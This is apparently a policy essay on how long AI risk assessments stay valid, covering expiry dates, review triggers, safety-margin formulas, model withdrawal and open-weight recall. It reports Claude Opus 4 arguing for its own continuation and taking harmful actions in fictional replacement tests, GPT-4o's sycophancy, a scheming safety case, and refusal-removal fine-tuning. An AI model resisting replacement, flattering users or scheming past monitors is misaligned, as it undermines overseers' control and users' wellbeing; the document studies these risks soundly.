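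The argument that most of the risk comes from newer models is sound for an old model that is far less capable and at least as well protected. It is weaker for an old model with worse safeguards, since an attacker who can't get help from the newest model may get it from last year's. It is hard to say how often this happens, because a provider can also apply its latest filters to an old model. The argument is weakest for open-weight models, where the developer can't add a filter. An old model in a good enough scaffold might even match frontier models again, and Brundage and colleagues' definition covers systems as well as models.

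The shortage of evaluators is the strongest of these objections. There are currently too few to fully reassess every model every few months, but a check can be much smaller than a full reassessment. Jackson and colleagues describe partial validation, in which reviewers examine only one component of a risk model, or one change to it. For example, a developer could run an old model in this year's best scaffold on only the five tasks that worry it most, or compare an assumption with new experimental results. Some developers already study how much better novice hackers do with a model's help, and a new study could show whether an old estimate of that improvement was too low.

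An expiry date could still give readers false comfort, which is a reason not to rely on a date alone. If the assessment also lists what would make it wrong sooner, readers have less reason to treat the date as a guarantee.

### The case for expiry

If a risk assessment has no end date, the model stays approved even if nobody checks it again. The developer would have to choose to look for problems in a product that is earning money, knowing that a bad result could force it to restrict or withdraw the model. Barrett and colleagues warn that conflicting incentives and confirmation bias can already affect safety cases that developers write themselves. An end date requires the developer to check again and show that the old conclusion still applies.

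Small changes can also add up. A developer might reasonably decide that a 15% improvement from a new scaffold isn't worth a reassessment. But if ten such improvements build on one another, the result is about a fourfold increase (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4), even though no single step was large enough to prompt a review. A reassessment on a set date would measure all ten together.

People also forget how they tested a model. Testers leave, and the software they used stops working. If nobody repeats the work for two years, a later team may have to start again, which would make the reassessment slower and more expensive.

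These arguments support an end date as a way of making somebody check the assessment, but they don't show that a model has become more dangerous by a certain age. If a quick check finds that nothing important has changed, the developer can renew the assessment.

### A safety case with no stated lifetime

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. The argument has two parts:

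1. To cause severe harm inside the company, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also have basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, though they had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had used the case that way. They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but found that it hadn't specified what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument. Google DeepMind expected the case to hold in the near future. The closest thing to a time limit that the reviewers cite is the company's alert threshold, which is meant to leave enough room until the next regular round of tests.

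They recommend that developers state how long a safety case should hold, justify that period, and list the changes that would end it sooner, such as model updates, jumps in capability or wider deployment. They also want measurable limits and a way to detect when the system has passed them.

Their main reason for a limited lifetime applies better to the next model than to one whose weights are frozen. Developers want models that plan well and understand their situation because they make better products, so each new model is likely to weaken an argument that relies on models lacking those abilities. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's weights were frozen, so they weren't going to improve. Barrett and colleagues also raise the problem that test results for one version may not apply to an updated one, which freezing the weights avoids.

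But a frozen model can still gain some of the missing abilities from outside. For example, a scaffold could give it long-term memory or documents describing how the company monitors it. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the safety case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. If it covers only the model, adding a memory system doesn't contradict the safety case, but the case no longer describes the system employees are using. A developer has to say what system it assessed before anyone can tell which changes make the assessment out of date.

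The review also found problems that an expiry date would not have fixed. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. Repeating the same tests every six months would give more recent results, but the evidence about real use would still be weak.

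They also disputed the first part of the argument by citing cases in which people caused enormous damage without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change. If that can happen by accident, an AI with the same access may not need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause similar damage.

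Both accidents were publicly known when Google released the model, so a reviewer could have raised them on the first day. The review came out in April 2026, ten months after the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven months before its retirement. A serious outside criticism should therefore be a reason to reassess a model, even if nothing about the model or its surroundings has changed.

Barrett and colleagues don't explain how a developer should calculate the period it has to justify. Their list of triggers also doesn't clearly cover tools that other people build, although "capability jumps" could include them.

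### Dates, triggers or monitoring?

With fixed dates, outsiders can easily see whether a report came out on time. But the experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed out that relying on a calendar alone can be too slow when conditions change quickly and can waste work when they don't. They reached no consensus on how often to update a risk model, but generally agreed that fixed dates alone were not enough and that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt updates.

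Jackson and colleagues list possible triggers, including a significantly more capable model, a documented new kind of attack campaign, new test results and the failure of a core assumption. To make the last trigger usable, participants wanted risk assessors to record every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. An assessor could then check new information against the list. For example, if an assessment assumed that a certain attack takes an expert a week, a police report of a teenager doing it in a day should reopen that part.

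Triggers work only if somebody notices the event and has the authority to act on it. The information is scattered among providers' usage logs, security companies' reports and incident databases. Workshop participants suggested that governments or independent bodies could help collect it. They mentioned NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. With a similar system for AI, an accident at one company could prompt checks at all the others. This happened informally in 2026, when an accident at OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own logs.

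Continuous monitoring can detect some changes within minutes, such as a filter that has stopped running or a sudden rise in suspicious requests. It can't measure a model ability that nobody has yet tried to use through the provider's service, and it doesn't cover downloaded copies of open-weight models.

Brundage and colleagues propose using all three designs and matching each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each prompt a review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as an API's behaviour, configuration and patterns of use. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and an auditor would flag or downgrade it if one of them changed materially. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change must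 be to count as material, and they warn auditors against overreacting to small ones.

Most of the events in their proposal happen inside the company. A scaffold that a stranger publishes for an old model is neither a training run nor a release, so the proposal would need an extra trigger to catch it. Applied to the four factors of a frozen API model's risk, the same principle might give the following plan:

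| Factor | How it tends to change | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Day by day | Continuous monitoring of usage |
| Capability with current tools | In jumps, when a better technique appears | A small retest after each major technique, and a broader one by a fixed date |
| Failure of safeguards | Within hours of a new jailbreak | Automatic checks that filters are running, and constant test attacks |
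| Harm per success | Over months or years | A yearly review of defences |

A fixed review date limits how long an important change can go unnoticed. With a review every six months, a change that the developer misses at first goes unnoticed for three months on average and six at most, provided the review is good enough to find it. Without one, a change missed four months after release could go unnoticed until the model retires, which for GPT-5 would have meant another year.

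### How long could an assessment last?

A developer can estimate an end date from its safety margin. Suppose it measures the margin in compute-equivalent terms, so that a margin of 4 means the model would need an improvement worth four times its training compute to become dangerous. If post-training enhancements improve the model by a factor of *g* each year, the total improvement after *t* years is *gᵗ*. The assessment holds while

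*gᵗ* < *M*

where *M* is the margin. Taking logarithms gives the time at which the margin runs out:

***T* = ln(*M*) ÷ ln(*g*)**

A fourfold margin lasts *T* = ln 4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.26 years if growth is threefold per year, and about 0.6 years if it is tenfold. These growth rates are illustrative because nobody has measured the real one.

| Safety margin | Validity at threefold yearly growth | Validity at tenfold yearly growth |
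|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 15 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 12 months |
| 20 | 33 months | 16 months |

The validity period starts when the developer tests the model, which is usually before release. It also has to leave time for the next assessment. Barrett and colleagues' review took three months, so with a seven-month validity period, a review of that length would have to start no later than four months after testing.

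A developer can also rearrange the formula to find the margin that would cover a model's whole time in service, *M* = *gᵀ*. A model served for 16 months would need a margin of about 4.3 at threefold growth and about 22 at tenfold growth. A developer that can show a margin that large has a reasonable argument for skipping scheduled capability tests, though it would still need to monitor the safeguards.

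Poor elicitation shortens the validity period. If the original testers missed an improvement worth a factor of two, a fourfold margin was really only twofold. At threefold growth, that halves the validity period from 15 months to less than 8.

If a developer sets its margin in expected harm instead of capability alone, the yearly growth rates of the four factors multiply. Suppose attempts grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, the chance that the model is capable enough doubles, the chance that safeguards fail grows by a factor of 1.5, and better defences reduce the harm per success to 0.8 of its earlier level. Expected harm then grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 3.6 a year, and a fourfold margin lasts about 13 months. If defences improved fast enough to cancel the other changes, *g* would be 1 or less and the margin would never run out. This could happen with some old models, and a fixed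 expiry date would not account for it.

The formula's biggest weakness is that it assumes steady growth. Most of the single enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey would use up a fourfold margin at once, at least on the tests they helped with. A model with such jumps needs a different calculation. If jumps large enough to use up the margin arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance that none has arrived after *t* years is

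e^(−*λt*)

Suppose such a jump comes once every two years on average, so *λ* is 0.5. The assessment then has a 22% chance of becoming wrong within six months and a 39% chance within a year. To keep that chance below 10%, the developer would have to reassess the model after about two and a half months, compared with 15 months under steady threefold growth. Reassessing that often would be expensive and would usually find nothing. With large jumps, it makes more sense to watch for new techniques and test the model when one appears, or to leave a much larger margin at release.

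Six months is a reasonable limit on the time between reviews for the most capable models, given how uncertain the growth rate is. That is just under the seven months that a fourfold margin lasts at tenfold annual growth. Companies serve most models for 12 to 29 months, so each would need one to four reassessments. If each reassessment took as much work as Barrett and colleagues' review, the total would be 4 to 16 person-months per model. For a model far below any dangerous level, a yearly check would probably be enough.

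### Nuclear reviews

Nuclear regulators already ask operators to re-examine plants that may have run without trouble for years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's draft guide *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* recommends a comprehensive safety review about ten years after a plant starts operating and every ten years after that. The 2013 guide it would replace, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants*, uses the same typical interval.

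The draft gives ten reasons for the interval, but only two, ageing and the combined effect of modifications, are about changes to the plant itself. The others include new scientific knowledge, lessons from accidents elsewhere, and changes in the hazards, the staff and the area around the plant. A reactor that still meets every requirement it met when it opened can need a new assessment because a town has grown up next to it. Similarly, an old AI model can need a new assessment when people connect it to new tools.

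The IAEA says these ten-year reviews supplement routine checks and special reviews after major events, rather than replace them. It also accepts that a country may use a continuous programme instead of the ten-year review, if the programme has enough scope, frequency, depth and rigour to achieve the same results. One advantage of a continuous programme is that the operator doesn't have to make many improvements at once.

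The ten-year interval would be too long for AI models, since almost none stay in service that long on a company's own servers. A single nuclear review can take up to three years, which is longer than companies serve most models. The number of reviews is closer, since a plant that runs for 40 years would have three, and a model served for 29 months and reviewed every six months would have four.

The comparison also fails because engineers understand nuclear plants better than AI models. Jackson and colleagues note that standard methods for calculating nuclear risk assume that engineers can identify most types of failure in advance. They can't do this for a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything, so a review that worked through a fixed list of failures could miss a serious one. A nuclear plant also has an operator who can carry out the improvements, while a model with open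 weights may have thousands of operators unknown to the developer.

### Expiring certificates

The US and Canadian governments put an end date on certificates for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. A module that passes under the current standard goes on an active list for five years, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's page *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. It then moves to a "historical" list, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

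NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that federal agencies shouldn't put a historical module in a new system, but can keep using it in an existing one if they judge the risk acceptable. NIST has a separate status, "revoked", for certificates that are no longer valid. An AI regulator could copy this distinction, so that an overdue reassessment would change a model's status without immediately cutting off every customer.

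NIST can also end a whole generation of certificates at once. On September 21, 2026, it moved those issued under an older standard, FIPS 140-2, to the historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). For AI models, the equivalent would be to retire all assessments that used an outdated test method, whatever their age.

The scheme also shows the risk of delays. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released a version with new algorithms in April 2025, and that version received its certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. Hurst (2026) points out in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that organisations can face a deadline without a certified product that would let them meet it. If AI reassessments took 19 months, providers would retire most API models before the results came out. An expiry rule therefore needs enough evaluators to renew assessments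 on time, or regulators will have to keep granting extensions.

A certificate also covers much less than an AI risk assessment should. It shows that a module meets the security requirements of a written standard. No comparable standard exists for what a general-purpose model might help someone do.

### Old algorithms, new attacks

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". Both companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and they haven't published their methods.

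The algorithms became riskier even though nobody had altered them. The only new thing was a better way of attacking them. This seriously weakens the argument that a system is safe because it has a long safe record. Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic systems usually "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That record was real evidence, but it came from past attackers and methods.

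Scheduled planning was already under way. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach to replacing algorithms that a quantum computer could break. Six weeks later, the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. A discovery changed the timetable, and no certificate's end date would have revealed the weaknesses. But the earlier planning helped, because replacement standards were ready when organisations needed them. Otto concludes that the ability to change algorithms quickly is a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

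The comparison with AI models is imperfect. Cryptographers can say quite precisely what an algorithm should prevent, and anyone can study a published algorithm and try to break it. Nobody can write an equally precise claim for a general-purpose model, and outsiders can't examine the weights of an API model. The new cryptographic standards also rely on mathematics that doesn't share the old algorithms' weaknesses, whereas a company that withdraws an old AI model usually moves its customers to a more capable one, which may bring greater risks.

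## What can be done if a reassessment finds more risk?

The provider of an API model can tighten its filters, limit who uses it or switch it off, although switching it off gets harder once people depend on it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to the copies people already have, so the developer has the best chance to reduce the risk before release.

### What can the provider of an API model do?

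O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) listed the main options in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The options are meant for cases where a developer misses a danger before release or somebody makes a released model more capable. The five types of response are limits on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The report treats monitoring as a separate step, which developers use to decide when to respond.

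The table puts the main measures in rough order of severity and matches them to the four factors of expected harm.

| Response | Example | Factor it mainly lowers | Effect on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Staff review accounts that send suspicious requests | Chance that safeguards fail | Less privacy |
| Updated filters | The provider blocks output that looks like malware | Chance that safeguards fail | Some harmless requests fail |
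| Narrower access | The provider bans accounts, caps requests per hour or serves only approved customers | Attempts | Some people lose access or have to wait |
| Fewer tools or features | The provider turns off web browsing or fine-tuning | Chance that the model is capable enough | Some products stop working |
| Early retirement | The provider withdraws the model | Attempts | Everyone has to switch |

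A narrow response works best when the developer knows why the risk went up. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a company raises the number of prompts its customers can send per hour. AI agents that used to stall after a few minutes now run properly, and one group uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. A similar limit would be a sensible first response if a larger token budget made a model dangerous at hacking, though an attacker could get around it by spreading the work over many accounts.

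Sometimes withdrawing the model is the only response that is fast enough. In a second invented case, attackers use a rival company's leaked model to write jailbreaks faster than the provider can block them. The provider considers keeping its own model available to approved customers, but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model for everyone.

A provider can act this quickly only if it has prepared. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers decide in advance which findings should trigger a response, and that their contracts with customers give them the right to restrict a model. Customers whose services affect people's safety also need a backup.

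Companies and regulators have since adopted parts of this approach. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI is about to retire a hacking model and tells its users to move to "the most capable cyber model available to you", which implies that customers have different levels of access. The European Commission can now order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up to O'Brien and colleagues' report, includes these corrections as one of several layers of defence.

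OpenAI also reserves the right to shorten its usual notice period if it has safety or compliance concerns. But its policy doesn't specify how serious a concern must be or how little notice customers might get, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to act when a reassessment reaches a certain result.

### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o?

The dispute over GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company trying to withdraw a model that people relied on. It began with a separate problem, caused by an update that OpenAI made on April 25, 2025 to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and began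 restoring an earlier version after three days.

On August 7, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out that the older models disappeared from consumer accounts without notice as soon as GPT-5 arrived, and that old GPT-4o conversations opened in the new model. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

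Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for subscribers. By August 12 it was again a default option for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He later admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Fifteen days may not count as "plenty of notice". OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had given newer models more of the warmth and creativity that people liked in GPT-4o. Out of 500 million users, 0.1% would be 500,000 people. Users protested again, and Fortune (2026) describes thousands of messages about GPT-4o arriving during a live interview with Altman. Altman said that relationships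 with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

OpenAI didn't present the February withdrawal as a safety recall. Its announcement doesn't give flattery or emotional dependence as a reason, and the withdrawal left the API unchanged. One chat version, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, was already due to leave the API three days later, but VentureBeat reported that the other versions would stay. The last general-purpose GPT-4o snapshots are due to shut down in January 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT. OpenAI may have had safety concerns that it didn't mention, but if it had considered the model itself too dangerous, it probably wouldn't have kept selling it to developers, who could use it to build a companion app.

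OpenAI reversed a three-day-old update, but when it removed a fifteen-month-old model from ChatGPT, it had to bring the model back within a week. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as more people built on it. They noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. A reassessment may therefore find that new tools and jailbreaks have made a model riskier just when it has become hardest to remove.

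The warmth that users wanted back was similar to the quality that had worried OpenAI in April. People who depended on GPT-4o emotionally were probably among those most opposed to losing it, so a provider can't treat strong demand for a model as evidence that it is good for its users.

OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o went further because the company first offered replacements and waited for most people to switch. That took six months, which would be far too slow for a model that was helping people build weapons. The case is weaker evidence of how users or the company would respond to such a danger, because OpenAI never asked people to give up GPT-4o for safety reasons.

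### What does retirement cost?

Customers have to test and often rewrite their software before they can switch models. OpenAI advises them to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and price. With little notice, they may have to skip those checks, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that suddenly shutting down a model could lead to deaths in some industries. If the danger comes from a few users or one feature, restricting those users or that feature first gives everyone else time to switch.

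Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that retiring models has several downsides, including that researchers can no longer compare old models with new ones. Retirement also makes risk assessments harder to check. If someone discovers a new way to elicit dangerous abilities, outsiders can't try it on a retired API model to see whether the original assessment left a large enough safety margin.

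Anthropic also worries that models may behave badly to avoid retirement. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. These artificial scenarios are weak evidence that a real retirement would provoke such behaviour, but they are still a reason to check what an agent can access before telling it it is about to be replaced.

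The last drawback on Anthropic's list, and in its view the most speculative, is that retirement might harm the models themselves. They might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and retirement might go against those preferences. Anthropic now interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, but it doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had grown attached to a particular model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes Opus 3, retired in January 2026, as the first model to go through the full process.

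Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This costs little, because a stored model is a file. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To answer questions, the same model must be loaded into the memory of specialised chips. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least eleven, plus extra memory for users' conversations.

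Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It can therefore afford to store all its old models but not to serve them all.

Stored weights let Anthropic's own researchers re-examine a retired model if a later discovery raises doubts about it, but the weights could also be stolen. The most drastic shutdown option that O'Brien and colleagues list is destroying the model. Anthropic's promise rules this out for released models, with no stated exception for dangerous ones. Keeping the weights seems reasonable for most models, since a thief would usually prefer a newer one, but it would be harder to defend for a model that had turned out to be exceptionally dangerous.

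Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Any such model would first need a new risk assessment, because people could connect it to tools years newer than those in its original tests.

### Why can't anyone recall open weights?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When the April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused problems, OpenAI restored the previous version on its own servers, which switched every ChatGPT user back to it. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot replace the copies on other people's computers.

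Meta tried to stop the spread of its first Llama model by sending copyright takedown requests to sites with unofficial copies. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Meta eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the requests.

A publisher can take a model down, as Runway did in August 2024 when it removed its image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. In December 2023, Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in the dataset behind the model, and one of them later called for the withdrawal of models trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained models. Two safety experts who had been asking companies why the model was still available believed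 their questions had prompted the removal. They wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) that people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the previous month.

The model remained available on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of models built on it. Other people soon put copies back on Hugging Face. By early 2025, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had over 3 million downloads a month there, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). That is about half the earlier figure, but the takedown may not explain the drop. Newer image generators had come out since, and automatic downloads from the old address would have failed until someone updated the software.

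Hosts can still reduce harm by removing models. Bengio and colleagues describe removal as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users had made many of these models to produce sexual images without consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the banned models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that volunteers moved copies to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" and built a separate website for finding them.

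404 Media found about a tenth as many models as Civitai had deleted, so most hadn't reappeared on Hugging Face, though more copies may exist elsewhere. Hugging Face left some up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Civitai had announced the ban before deleting anything, which gave the volunteers time to save copies. Advance notice helps customers of an API model leave safely, but with open weights it also helps people keep a dangerous model in circulation.

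10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, likewise found that repackaged copies of models without refusals survive after the original page disappears.

A host can find exact copies of a model by comparing file fingerprints, but any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. Tse and colleagues describe methods that could help find altered copies, either by working out which original a model came from or by hiding a mark in the weights that survives modification. A host could use these methods to search its own site, but not people's private computers. Companies that run open models for customers could also stop offering a dangerous one, and customers who could not run it themselves would lose access.

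A warning helps only if people read it and follow it. One copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, posted by the user flishh, keeps the original instructions not to impersonate people without their consent and to run the model with a safety checker, but anyone can ignore the first instruction and switch off the checker. Warnings are more useful to people who want to avoid harm, such as a company that has built the model into a product.

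A finding of higher risk may be most useful to defenders. If a developer discovers that a new scaffold lets its old model exploit a certain kind of software flaw, it can tell software makers privately so that they can fix the flaw before attackers notice it. This lowers the harm from every copy of the model, including those the developer doesn't know about. For biological threats, the developer might warn companies that screen DNA orders. Such defences take longer to put in place than a filter, and they depend on people who didn't make the decision to release the model.

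### Can a developer test the worst case before release?

An open release can't be undone, so a developer can first try to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could, and publish the weights only if the resulting risk is acceptable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

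They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its other abilities. They then trained it further in biology and hacking, and compared the results with OpenAI's o3 and leading open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

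| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Biology questions, with a web browser | 264 contest challenges, with a command line and a browser |
| Improvement | Substantial, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight, and possibly due to chance |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three | No better on any test |
| Remaining weakness | Well below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Couldn't complete any simulated network attack without hints |

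In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the retrained model did about as well as o3. It scored roughly three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions didn't reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in either area. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

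This is a much better test than checking how often the original model refuses, because an attacker can remove the refusals. The comparison with other open models was also fairly cautious because OpenAI didn't retrain them. It therefore probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might draw more capability from the model. Their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, and they didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their tests measured performance on harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack, so the link to real harm is uncertain.

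Repeated attempts could also affect the risk. Researchers estimated that one model would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching a copy of a piece of software for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone who wanted to stay hidden on a live system. As computing gets cheaper, attackers will be able to afford more tries.

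The study doesn't estimate how long its conclusions will hold, which is its most important gap for a model that nobody can recall. The safety margin for an open model must last as long as people use copies of it. At the illustrative rate of threefold improvement a year, an open-weight model in use for five years would need a 243-fold margin (3⁵), compared with about 4.3-fold for an API model served for 16 months. The true five-year figure is probably lower, because one set of weights can't keep improving at the same rate forever, but nobody has measured where the gains stop.

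Developers can try to build in more protection by removing dangerous material from the data before training. The evidence that this works is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. The method's success may depend on how thoroughly a developer filters.

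Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continues. They call for more work on models that resist harmful fine-tuning, and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, since that step can't be undone. Casper and colleagues, and Tse and colleagues, describe staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access and watches how people use the model. For example, it could offer the model through an API for six months before publishing the weights. Early users would need to be able to fine-tune the model and build their own scaffolds, since people will make those changes once they have the weights. If early users find a serious problem, the developer can still keep the weights private.
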